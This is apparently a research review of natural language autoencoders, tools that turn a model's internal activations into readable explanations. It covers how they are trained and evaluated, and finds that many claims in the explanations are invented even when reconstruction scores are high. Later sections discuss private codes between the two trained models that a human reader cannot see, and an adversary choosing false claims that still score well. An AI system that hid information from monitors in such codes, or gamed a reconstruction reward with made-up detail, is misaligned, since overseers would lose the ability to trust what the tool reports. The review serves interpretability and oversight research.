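The average error is 0.24. The average activation is (0.5, 0.5), and guessing it every time would give an error of 0.5. So the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.5 = 0.52.

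Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that when both vectors have the same fixed length, the error depends only on the angle between them and equals 2(1 − cos), where cos is their cosine similarity. The first reconstruction above has a cosine of 0.96 with its activation, which gives the error of 0.08. A cosine can make a reconstruction look better than it is. The guess (0.5, 0.5) has a cosine of 0.71 with both activations, even though it contains no information about either and its FVE is 0.

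### The start-up stage and the summaries

An untrained copy of the target writes only nonsense about an activation, so training begins with examples to imitate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each shortened text. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the FVE is usually about 0.3 to 0.4.

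Opus 4.5 was asked to list the four or five features that a language model would be "thinking about" to predict what comes next, with the last feature describing the very end of the text. One text, about a Korean royal court in 1519, broke off at "Annals of the Jos". Opus 4.5 wrote, among other things, that the name of the dynasty had to be completed.

Opus 4.5 guessed what another model might be computing without seeing the activations, much as the model that wrote the LatentQA answers worked from the instructions alone. These guesses serve as labels in the start-up stage, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that they introduce unknown biases. The next stage uses no labels.

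Leaving out the start-up stage doesn't work well either. In some early runs without it, the explanations degenerated into garbled text even as the FVE increased. The error contains no term for readability, and the reconstructor can learn to decode text that people can't. (Whether readable explanations might also carry a hidden code is a separate question.)

### Rewarding the verbalizer, correcting the reconstructor

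In the main stage, the two models train on the same batches but by different methods. The reconstructor trains by ordinary regression, taking one training step per batch towards predicting the original activations from the explanations the verbalizer has just written.

The verbalizer can't learn this way because it affects the error only through its choice of words, and words can't change by small amounts. It learns by reinforcement instead. For the open models, it writes a group of different explanations for each activation. Each explanation's reward is the negative of its reconstruction error, and training makes those with rewards above the group's average more likely. Suppose it writes two explanations for the activation (0, 1). The reconstructor turns the first into (0.6, 0.8), with an error of 0.40, and the second into (0.28, 0.96), with an error of 0.08. The second error is below the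 average of 0.24, so the verbalizer becomes more likely to write that explanation. This step treats the reconstructor as a fixed scorer.

A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the model $V_0$ that came out of the start-up stage. With the same divergence that Belrose and colleagues used for the tuned lens, the verbalizer maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V\,\|\,V_0\big).$$

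A string of rare symbols might help the reconstructor, but $V_0$ would almost never generate it, so the penalty would be large. A small penalty weight $\beta$ seems to be enough. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reimplemented the procedure for Qwen3-8B with $\beta = 0.01$, eight explanations per activation and 500 training steps.

The penalty favours the style of Opus 4.5's summaries whether or not that style suits the activation. Even with the penalty, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that writing quality declined steadily during training. Part of the decline may come from the logarithm they applied to the reward. In informal tests, removing it slowed training but gave noticeably more coherent explanations at the same FVE.

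The autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ended with an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised the FVE by about the same amount. Others have reached similar values on open models. The pseudonymous ceselder, in *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, reports a rise from 0.53 to about 0.78 over 800 steps.

### Reading one explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the words "A rhyming couplet: He saw a carrot and had to grab it," followed by a line break. The model's next line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before it wrote that line, the autoencoder had explained the activation at the line break in five paragraphs, condensed here:

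| What the explanation claims | What the text contains |
|---|---|
| A humorous verse about an animal, probably a rabbit | A verse, but no rabbit yet |
| A collection headed "Foolish poetry!", with a rabbit that takes carrots | No such heading |
| Someone asking "Can you fix this poem?", a line about a white jacket, and a joke about a rabbit | None of these |
| A joke whose second line reveals a "hopping, hungry rabbit" | No second line yet |
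| "Rabbit" and a line break at the end, with "habit" as a possible rhyme | A line break, after "grab it" |

Sentence by sentence, this description is poor. It mentions a heading and a jacket that aren't in the text, and it gets the last word wrong. But all five paragraphs mention a rabbit, and the general picture of a silly verse about to reach its rhyme is right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading explanations for their themes rather than their individual claims.

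They also give more weight to a claim that recurs over neighbouring tokens. To test this, they ran the autoencoder on the last ten tokens of each text and checked the claims made at the final token against the text. Claims that had also appeared at earlier positions were more often true. Recurrence is therefore a useful rule of thumb, but it isn't independent confirmation. The same verbalizer reads all ten activations, which come from nearly the same context, so it could easily repeat a mistake. The test also covers only claims about the text, which a user can check anyway.

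The mention of a rabbit is a claim about what the model was going to write. The theme alone isn't enough to tell whether Opus 4.6 had planned it, since anyone who recovered "carrot" from the activation might think of a rabbit. The experiment mentioned at the start, which changed the rhyme, is better evidence.

### Do the explanations become more informative?

Training rewards only reconstruction, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked separately whether the explanations become more informative to a reader as training proceeds. They used five tests in which they could anticipate what the activation should contain. One test, as Bazzani and Mossing describe it, uses a transcript of about 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside one option in each. Within a transcript, the square marks either the right option every time or a wrong option every time, and the explanation should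 reveal which.

Scores rose on all five tests for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On the classification test, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's score rose from 83% to 86%, so it had reached most of its final score by the end of the start-up stage, when the verbalizer had only learned to imitate summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the score isn't higher because the remaining information may be missing from the activation or hard to put into words, or because the test may be noisy.

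Higher FVE didn't correspond to better explanations across models. Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three models throughout, yet its autoencoder did best on four of the five tests. This is a reason not to rank autoencoders for different models by their FVE, though the target models differ too much to draw conclusions about scale.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all of these tests. Li and colleagues applied this control to earlier verbalizers, and by that standard the tests don't show that doing well requires the activation. They are useful for comparing autoencoders, especially at different points in one training run.

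Bazzani and Mossing looked for questions that the target model, Qwen3-8B, could not answer well from the text alone. They chose the age of a blog's author, a book's period and the native language of someone writing in English, and removed documents that revealed the answer. The model answered either from the document or from explanations of its own activations at four to eight places in the document. It did better from the explanations with almost all of the 32 wordings of the question.

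This result is more interesting than the earlier scores, but I would not take it as proof that the verbalizer reads the activations. The summaries used in the start-up stage came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model than Qwen, and they may have taught the verbalizer to mention things that Qwen would not. The information was certainly in the text, since Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen from the documents alone.

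They also ran a wider set of tests throughout training. Results on all of them improved over the first 100 steps. After that, the explanations kept getting better at revealing Taboo words and injected concepts, but got worse at revealing a book's period or the method behind a quick answer to a maths problem, even though the reconstructions were still improving. They suggest one possible reason: the reward favours whatever helps most to rebuild the vector, so the explanations may lose details that an auditor would rather have. A user who wants those details may be better off with an earlier checkpoint, and would need tests other than the FVE to find it.

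### Open descriptions against features and questions

A sparse autoencoder also learns by rebuilding activations. Its intermediate code is a short list of active features, which someone still has to label. A natural language autoencoder uses text as the code, which people can read directly. The text can also express combinations for which no feature exists. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the two methods agreed strongly on the same activations, although the text explanations often make more specific claims than a feature can support.

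The verbalizer is convenient, but like an activation oracle, it doesn't show which part of the activation led to which sentence. A sparse autoencoder's features are easier to trace because each is computed by a simple operation on the activation.

The main difference from an activation oracle is that these explanations don't require a question. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the explanations had been describing the user as Russian well before the reply. An investigator probably wouldn't have thought to ask about that. A question can also suggest its own answer. If asked whether the model took the user for a Russian, an oracle might say yes just because of the question. But the lack of a question is a drawback for anyone with a specific hypothesis, because if an explanation doesn't mention a property, the activation may still have contained it.

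### One layer, and 500 tokens for each activation

Whoever trains an autoencoder has to choose a single layer for it to read. For the three Claude models in the tests above, this layer was two thirds of the way through the model. The layers used for the four open models that Blasi Núñez and colleagues studied (20, 32, 41 and 53) are at about the same relative depth. This isn't always the best choice. Bazzani and Mossing trained an autoencoder on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B and found that, for six Taboo models, it revealed the secret word more reliably when they gave it an activation from an earlier layer, which it had not been trained on.

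They then gave the verbalizer the activations of 28 layers at once, while the reconstructor still rebuilt only layer 24. The verbalizer became more sensitive to the early-layer secrets and did about as well or better on the other tests. Having the reconstructor rebuild more layers did not clearly help.

Training takes a lot of compute, since it involves reinforcement learning with two language models. For Gemma-3-27B, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs to raise the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. That is nearly 600 GPU-hours, compared with about 10 for Karvonen and colleagues' oracle for the smaller Qwen3-8B. But training doesn't have to be repeated for every variant of a model. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues used existing autoencoders on lightly fine-tuned versions of the models they were trained to explain, reconstruction got noticeably worse only for the largest,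 Llama-3.3-70B.

Using the tool also takes a lot of compute. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to do this for anything longer, and users have to choose which parts of a long transcript to read.

Averaging the activations over a stretch of text would reduce the number of explanations, but Bazzani and Mossing found that it works for only some kinds of information. Taboo words show up mostly at the start of the assistant's turn, so averaging over more positions dilutes them. But when Qwen had made up a record it couldn't retrieve, signs of the fabrication were spread over the whole invented passage, so averaging made them easier to detect until the stretch grew longer than the passage.

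### A head start for oracles?

If training on reconstruction teaches a verbalizer to read activations in general, the verbalizer should also be a good starting point for an oracle, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* predicts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on Opus 4.6. They took the verbalizer at four points in its training and fine-tuned each version on Pan and colleagues' questions and answers. For comparison, they trained other copies of Opus 4.6 to reproduce up to 50 tokens of the text before an activation, a method called PastLens, and then gave them the same fine-tuning.

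Every oracle that started from an autoencoder beat one trained only on the questions. But the PastLens oracles often did just as well, and they were simpler and took less compute to train. However, after two or three million training examples, in one test their outputs were attempts to recite the preceding text rather than answers to the question.

More reinforcement learning didn't reliably produce a better oracle, and the version from the start-up stage sometimes beat the later ones. So the advantage over plain question training may come more from practice at turning activations into summaries than from the reconstruction reward. The comparison is fairly rough, because rewording a question could shift scores by 10% either way, and all the oracles learned from one narrow set of questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't currently consider an autoencoder the most practical route to a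 strong oracle, though they think a richer mix of training data might change that.

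## Whether a good reconstruction shows that an explanation is true

The reconstruction score is often the only way to check an explanation's claims about a model's internal state, so people may too readily treat a high score as evidence that the explanation is true.

### The argument for trusting the score

The reconstructor learns about a particular activation only from the explanation. If it rebuilds the activation much more accurately than guessing the average would, the explanation must contain information about that activation. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, note that the reconstruction score amounts to a lower bound on how much information the explanations carry. To show that a reader can use this information, they gave a judge model explanations from the four autoencoders that Anthropic released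 for open models, without the texts behind them. The judge picked a text's true continuation from ten candidates 96.6% to 99.0% of the time.

The second part of the argument is that explanations carry this information by being true. The reconstructor already understands English, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to ordinary prose. If both use words in their usual senses, the easiest way to convey that a text is a court ruling is to write "court ruling", and a false claim would make the reconstruction worse and lower the score. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from explanations, deleting true claims raised the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, which gives the argument some support. They say this might suggest that false claims will become rarer with more training.

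### Four activations and four false sentences

A toy case shows why the second part doesn't follow from the first. Suppose there are only four texts, each with an activation of two numbers, and the verbalizer and reconstructor have settled on the following explanations:

| Text | Activation | Explanation | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bread recipe | (1, 0) | "This is a football report" | (1, 0) |
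| A football report | (0, 1) | "This is a court ruling" | (0, 1) |
| A court ruling | (−1, 0) | "This is a love letter" | (−1, 0) |
| A love letter | (0, −1) | "This is a bread recipe" | (0, −1) |

Every explanation is false, but the reconstructor has learned which sentence goes with which activation, so its error is 0. Always guessing the average activation, (0, 0), would give an average squared error of 1, so the FVE is 1 − 0/1 = 1, the highest possible. All 24 ways to pair the four sentences with the four activations allow an FVE of 1. Every sentence is true in one of these pairings and false in nine, so the reconstruction error cannot be used to identify the true one.

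Šekrst and Geld make the same point by distinguishing between identifying an activation and describing it. In one of their examples, the explanation is that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to identify the activation. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new wording moved the rebuilt vector.

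In the deletion test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that deleting a false claim related to the text raised the reconstruction error more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld interpret this result in the same way. They argue that a measure of truth would treat all false claims alike, whereas one would expect this difference if the score measures closeness to the activation. On this view, true claims score well because they tend to be the closest.

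A reconstructor that already understands English is unlikely to arrive at the toy code by itself. The toy case therefore shows only that a perfect score doesn't rule out such a code. We would have to measure real autoencoders to learn how close they come to using one.

### Themes, names and details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the claims in its explanations against the text. The text supported 64% of claims about themes, but only 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the text.

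Deleting each claim in turn and checking whether the reconstruction gets worse doesn't reliably filter out false claims. True and false claims differed clearly only on average, and the results on individual texts were noisy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the reconstructor only a weak check on single claims. The tests also covered only claims about the input text, so they don't show how often an explanation is wrong about what the model is doing.

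*Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports a stricter test on an autoencoder released for Qwen2.5-7B. The test changes one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and checks whether the reconstruction gets worse. The original explanations scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of the 1,517 specific claims tested. The test misses many claims that matter. In a control with a topic known to be in the activation, it recovered the topic only 28% of the time. Dividing by that rate as a rough correction still gives a share of only about 7%.

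The score held up under paraphrasing but fell sharply when the content words were masked, so it depends mostly on the gist of the explanation. This is partly because the activation holds few details. Probes recovered specific facts from it about a third as accurately as the gist. The start-up summaries teach the verbalizer to write specific snippets, so it probably makes up details that the activation doesn't contain.

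### Trademark and copyright

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) uses the reconstructor to choose between accounts of the same activation. The experiment used a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 40 real conversations. It scored each account by the cosine similarity between the true activation and the activation rebuilt from that account.

The verbalizer's own explanation beat explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Another model then changed one claim in each explanation and left nearly all the wording as it was. In one case, it only replaced "trademark" with "copyright". The original beat these altered versions 60.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 47.1% to 72.8%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

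This result is weaker evidence than it looks because the experiment assumes that the original explanation is true. Lek and colleagues had a judge model check claims from what appears to be the same autoencoder, and it found 92.6% of them unsupported or contradicted by the text. If the original claim was usually false too, even a reconstructor that was very sensitive to truth would score near 50%. This part of the experiment also used only 35 conversations.

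The changes in the rebuilt activation don't depend on that assumption. The table shows how much each edit increased the angle between the rebuilt activation and the true one:

| Edit to the explanation | Increase in angle |
|---|---|
| Change one claim, keep the wording | 0.06° |
| Light paraphrase, keep every claim | 1.78° |
| Use another conversation's explanation | 23.86° |

Rewording the explanation without changing its claims lowered the reconstruction score about thirty times as much as changing one of the claims did. The score is nearly the same for both versions of the claim, whichever one is true.

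### Hidden codes

The explanations in the toy case work as a code that only one reconstructor can read. Real explanations might contain such a code in their choice of synonyms or the order of their points, where a reader wouldn't notice it. To look for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drops didn't grow over training. Rewriting the explanations to be coherent, or summarizing them in two or three sentences, lowered the FVE much more. But those edits also remove information, so the larger drops aren't clear evidence of a code.

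Denamganaï found much the same with paraphrases by a model that had not been trained with the autoencoder. The median paraphrase moved the rebuilt activation only 2.1% as far as substituting an explanation from another conversation did. One in twenty paraphrases moved it more than 25% as far, and it is impossible to tell which ones will from their text. Shuffling all the words in an explanation moved it 15.2% as far. Denamganaï interprets this as evidence that the verbalizer and reconstructor share a convention about word order. But the result doesn't require a private convention, because scrambled English is harder for any reader to understand.

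These tests can find a code that depends on the wording of an explanation, but not one that depends on its claims. If "This is a football report" stands for a bread recipe, its French translation still mentions football, and a reconstructor that reads French would still return the right activation. Finding such a code requires checking whether the claims are true, or using a second reconstructor that was never trained with the verbalizer.

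*Train the Model, Not the Reader* does both, using small models and texts generated from templates, so that the correct content of every slot is known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depended on. In the slots with these codes, the reconstruction depended on 53% to 89% of the claims. With an independently trained reconstructor, the share fell to between 8% and 23%, while the reconstruction still depended on the true claims. So ordinary reconstruction training can produce private codes without any incentive to hide information. The experiment shows that passing the paraphrase and translation tests isn't enough to rule out these codes, but it doesn't show that large autoencoders have them.

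### An autoencoder that starts from false statements

In the summer of 2026, researchers changed the summaries that a verbalizer imitates in its start-up stage to find out how much of the summaries' influence lasts. They trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code, but on 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. With unaltered summaries, the FVE reached 0.70, compared with Anthropic's 0.75.

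In the simplest experiment, the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, choosing a view that Qwen almost certainly doesn't hold. After the start-up stage, the verbalizer reliably ended its explanations with this sentence. Reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 of its roughly 780 steps. The researchers attribute this to the text's 150-token limit, since a sentence that is the same for every activation uses up space without helping the reconstructor.

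They then had Claude add expressions of love for Carthage to the summaries, for instance by comparing the momentum of a list to Carthaginian merchant networks. The share of explanations that mentioned Carthage fell to 9% after 100 steps of reinforcement learning and to 0.6% after 200. At the end, 2 of 1,000 explanations mentioned it, neither with affection, and one of these referred to Carthage College.

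Training on reconstruction removes habits that don't help the reconstructor. This gives some reassurance about quirks of the model that writes the summaries, if they are the same for every text. A bias that varies with the text can help identify the activation, so training is less likely to remove it.

The third experiment tested such a case. The researchers asked Claude for false statements related to each text. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. The table compares the resulting autoencoder with the one that started from ordinary summaries:

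| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the start-up stage | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the start-up stage | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 read explanations for 1,000 new texts and counted a claim as plausible if it judged the claim true of the text. The autoencoder that started from false statements ended with almost the same FVE as the other, but made less than a tenth as many plausible claims.

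The researchers suggest two reasons why this is possible. The first is that a few true statements may be enough for a good reconstruction. Even when told to make every statement false, Claude almost always quoted the end of the text correctly. The last paragraph of an explanation, which describes the last token, matters most to the reconstruction. Earlier work had found that removing it ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other two paragraphs has little effect. The researchers also trained an autoencoder from summaries cut down to their last paragraph, and it reached an FVE of 0.67 after only 540 steps.

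The other possible reason is that the false claims vary with the text in regular ways that the reconstructor can learn, as the sentences do in the toy case. The researchers compare this to subliminal learning, in which a model that learns another model's preferences among numbers also picks up its preferences among animals, though the two have no apparent connection.

Both could be true, but there is more direct evidence for the first. If last paragraphs alone give an FVE of 0.67 and full explanations give 0.70, the rest of the explanation adds very little to the score, so the score is almost no evidence of whether the rest is true. This matters because users can already read the last token in the text and usually want to know about the rest.

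The experiment used one small, fairly old model and little training data. A much larger share of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims are supported, so the 7.6% and 0.7% figures shouldn't be applied to it. Even so, its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of either Qwen autoencoder.

### Does training make explanations less true?

Research teams have found different trends in the rate of false claims during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it stayed roughly flat for the Claude models. In the Carthage researchers' control run, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6%. Lek and colleagues repeated the standard training on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, and found that the rate of unsupported claims increased by up to 11 percentage points as the FVE rose.

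The size of the models may explain some of the disagreement. In the autoencoders that Anthropic released, Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of claims were unsupported or contradicted for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 83.1% for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma and the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the figure was about 76%. Claude models may be better still at reading their own activations. The teams also used different judges and different definitions of a false claim, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. None of them found that ordinary training made false claims rarer, as one would expect if reconstruction rewarded truth. (The autoencoder that started from false statements did improve, but only from 0.08% to 0.7%.)

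Explanations can become more informative while this happens. In the same runs, Lek and colleagues compared how well the judge answered a question about a text when given that text's explanation and when given the explanation of a closely related text. The advantage of having the text's own explanation grew during training. One text gave the real name behind a stage name. Its explanation correctly conveyed that the text was about a person's real name, but gave three different invented names. A reader could learn the topic of the text from this explanation but could not trust any of the names.

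### Rewarding an incomplete truth

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reconstructor having to return a single vector. In the toy example, suppose the verbalizer can tell that the activation is either (1, 0) or (−1, 0), but not which. An honest explanation would give both as possibilities. If the reconstructor, whose output must have length 1, returns (1, 0), the squared error is 0 in one case and 4 in the other, for an average of 2. Every other guess of length 1 also gives an average of 2, and so does guessing without an explanation. The honest explanation therefore earns no reward, even though it rules out half the possibilities.

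In general, the lowest average error the reconstructor can reach is

$$2-2\lVert\mu(z)\rVert,$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations compatible with the explanation $z$. In the example, $\mu$ is (0, 0) with or without the explanation. Picking one of the two activations at random and naming it would also give an average of 2. So a verbalizer that knows only part of the answer loses nothing by inventing the rest.

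Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and asks it to remove the noise. Suppose that noise has moved (1, 0) to a point midway between (1, 0) and (0, 1). From this point alone, the reconstructor can't tell which of the two it came from. If the explanation rules out (0, 1), it can return the right one. Partial information now earns a reward. The verbalizer's reward combines the results over a range of noise levels:

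$$R(h,z)=-\frac12\int_{-8}^{8}\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\lVert\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(x_\lambda,\lambda,z)\rVert^2\big]\,d\lambda.$$

Here $x_\lambda$ is the noisy copy, $\epsilon$ is the noise, $\hat\epsilon$ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, and $\lambda$ is the log signal-to-noise ratio.

The table gives the share of claims that the text contradicted or didn't support:

| Target model | Anthropic's release | Standard training, repeated | Flow-NLA |
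|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | None | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The explanations remained about as useful to the judge, whose accuracy on classification questions about the text was within a percentage point of what it achieved with standard training. The explanations also had fewer faults, such as repetition and sentences that contradicted one another.

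Flow-NLA mostly prevents the deterioration that standard training causes. Its share of unsupported claims stayed near or below the level after the start-up stage, but the share was still 61% to 73%. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward, like the old one, favours explanations that predict the activation rather than ones that agree with the text, so it may still reward unsupported wording. They also warn that it is hard to credit the whole improvement to the new reward, because there were differences in how they ran the models and they relied on automated judges.

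### Changing the target model

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* first tries to fix the verbalizer by rewarding it for claims that the reconstruction depends on. The reward went up, but the claims did no better on an independent check. The verbalizer had mainly learned to restructure its sentences in ways that raised the reward.

The paper therefore proposes training the target model, with a method called RECAP. A researcher chooses some content in advance, such as whether particular words occur in the text, and attaches linear classifiers that predict this content from the activation. The target model then trains to reduce its ordinary language-modelling loss and the classifiers' loss together:

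$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{language}}(\theta)+w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifiers}}(\theta,\phi),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the target model's weights, $\phi$ for the classifiers' weights, and $w$ sets how much the classifiers count. This pushes the model to keep the chosen content in a form that a linear probe can read.

In the experiments with templates, new verbalizers trained on such models stated the chosen content correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. Results on Pythia-160M, a small language model with ordinary text as its input, were more modest:

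| Pythia-160M | Without RECAP | With RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Words the verbalizer stated that were really in the text | 6% | 44% |
| Words in the text that the verbalizer stated | 7% | 29% |
| Chance that a probe ranks a true claim above a false one | 82% | 96% |
| The same, when an adversary picks the lies that reconstruct best | 51% | 95% |

The last row is the best argument against using reconstruction to detect lies. An adversary replaced true words in the explanations with false ones, choosing those that gave the highest score. This removed about 87% of the usual penalty for a lie. The probe was still reliable on the RECAP model because its input is the activation, which edits to the explanation can't change.

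With 64 chosen words, language-modelling loss rose by 0.010 nats, too little to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, it rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats. Further fine-tuning makes the chosen content harder to read within a few hundred steps, unless the classifiers keep training too.

Verifying a claim with RECAP depends on the probe, which covers only content that someone chose in advance. For other words, RECAP gave no advantage. The method therefore suits a developer who knows what to monitor and controls the model's training, but it gives up the main attraction of open descriptions, which is that they can mention content nobody thought to look for.

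### Scoring a claim against its negation

Denamganaï proposes comparing how well the autoencoder reconstructs an activation from a claim and from the claim's negation. Exactly one of the two is true, so the test needs only to find which scores higher, without setting a threshold for a good score. Training could also reward the verbalizer and reconstructor for ranking true accounts above false ones. The proposal is untested. The "trademark" experiment used rival claims instead of negations, and its 60.2% shows that an existing autoencoder makes such comparisons poorly, which doesn't establish how well a new one would do.

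Training this way would require knowing which account is true. Question-and-answer training has the same limitation, and autoencoders were meant to avoid it.

Šekrst and Geld would change how researchers report the results rather than the training. They want researchers to separate the parts of an explanation that identify the activation from claims about what it does, and to mark those claims as hypotheses until someone tests them by changing the activation. They also propose publishing the error rate for claims about the text and treating it as the minimum error rate for claims that nobody can check. The first proposal would take little work and would help readers. The second works only if the verbalizer is at least as unreliable about the model's processing as it is about the text. Denamganaï points out that it could be more or less reliable about the processing, depending on how distinctly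 the activation encodes each kind of information.

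## Checking an explanation by changing the activation

A good reconstruction can't show that the target model uses what an explanation mentions, because an activation can contain information that no later layer uses. Suppose an activation is (1, 5, 7), its third number encodes the speaker's country, and the remaining layers use only the first two numbers. A linear probe could recover the country perfectly, and an autoencoder would have to convey it to rebuild the vector exactly. But replacing the 7 with any other number wouldn't change the model's output.

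To test whether the model uses the information an explanation describes, researchers change the part of the activation that the explanation names and compare the new output with the one they predicted. A big enough change in any direction will disturb a model, so they also need to compare the effect with that of a random or unrelated change of the same size.

### Removing the directions a lens relies on

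Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens in this way, using a procedure they call causal basis extraction. It searches for the directions in the activation that most affect the lens's read-out. To remove a direction $v$, they set the activation's component along it to the average for a large dataset. If $v$ is the direction of the third number and the average there is 3, then (1, 5, 7) becomes (1, 5, 3). The influence of $v$ on a function $f$, such as the lens, is the average change in its output:

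$$\sigma(v;f)=\mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\big],$$

where $r(h,v)$ is the activation after the removal. The procedure finds the most influential direction, then the most influential one at right angles to it, and so on. The researchers then removed each direction from the model's own activations and measured how much the model's output changed.

This test gave the rank correlation of 0.89 in Pythia 410M. At the reported layer, every direction that influenced the lens's output also influenced the model's. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens, since removing even the least influential directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

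A lens could still rely on the right directions but translate them into the wrong words, for instance by showing "cat" where the model moves towards "dog". Belrose and colleagues checked for this in the smaller Pythia 160M. They replaced the part of an activation that lies in the lens's ten most influential directions with the same part of an activation from another text. Then they compared the change in the read-out with the change in the model's output. The two changes matched better in later layers, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

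*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) reports better results on both tests for a lens that uses the model's own MLP blocks instead of a trained matrix. This seems plausible because such a lens is closer to the model's own computation.

These tests evaluate a lens as a whole. They don't show that any particular word in a read-out is correct, and a lens trained to match the model's output should do fairly well on them anyway.

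### Exchanging one word for another

The Jacobian lens makes it possible to test single words, because it assigns each token a direction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a swap that exchanges the amounts of two words in an activation. If $V$ is the matrix whose two columns are the directions for "spider" and "ant", its pseudoinverse $V^{\dagger}$ gives the two amounts, $c=V^{\dagger}h$. With $c'$ for the same amounts in reverse order, the new activation is

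$$h'=h+V(c'-c).$$

If the directions were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the activation (5, 1, 7) would become (1, 5, 7). The part of the activation outside the two directions stays the same.

Gurnee and colleagues applied this swap to "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5's top answer changed from "8" to "6", the number of legs on an ant. In another test, the model completed a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night", and the lens showed "fight" before the model began the second line. Exchanging "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, which suggests that the swap altered a plan rather than only pushing the model to write "light" at the end.

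They then tested 50 factual questions with an unstated middle step, each time replacing that step with a random alternative from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier than swapping the answers themselves, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This is evidence against the concern that the direction for "spider" might contain a little of "8" and so change the answer directly, because both swaps should then take effect at the same depth.

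The researchers also compared changes inside and outside the J-space. They derived a vector for each concept without using the lens, split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and rescaled both parts to the same size. The model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swaps along the J-space part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, and swaps along the remainder did so in 5%, although the remainder held about 93% of the vector's variance.

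The method partly guarantees that result, because the lens selects directions for their effect on words. A similar test on 90 two-step questions is more informative, since the model never has to name the concept that the researchers change. Changing the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of trials, and changing the remainder did so in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, so that later layers couldn't write the new concept back into J-space.

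### A correct word that makes no difference

The most useful of these experiments for judging explanations concerns a word that the lens reads correctly every time. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in various languages, followed by different tasks. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the read-outs whatever the task was. They then exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in the activations of the question:

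| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | Yes | Yes |

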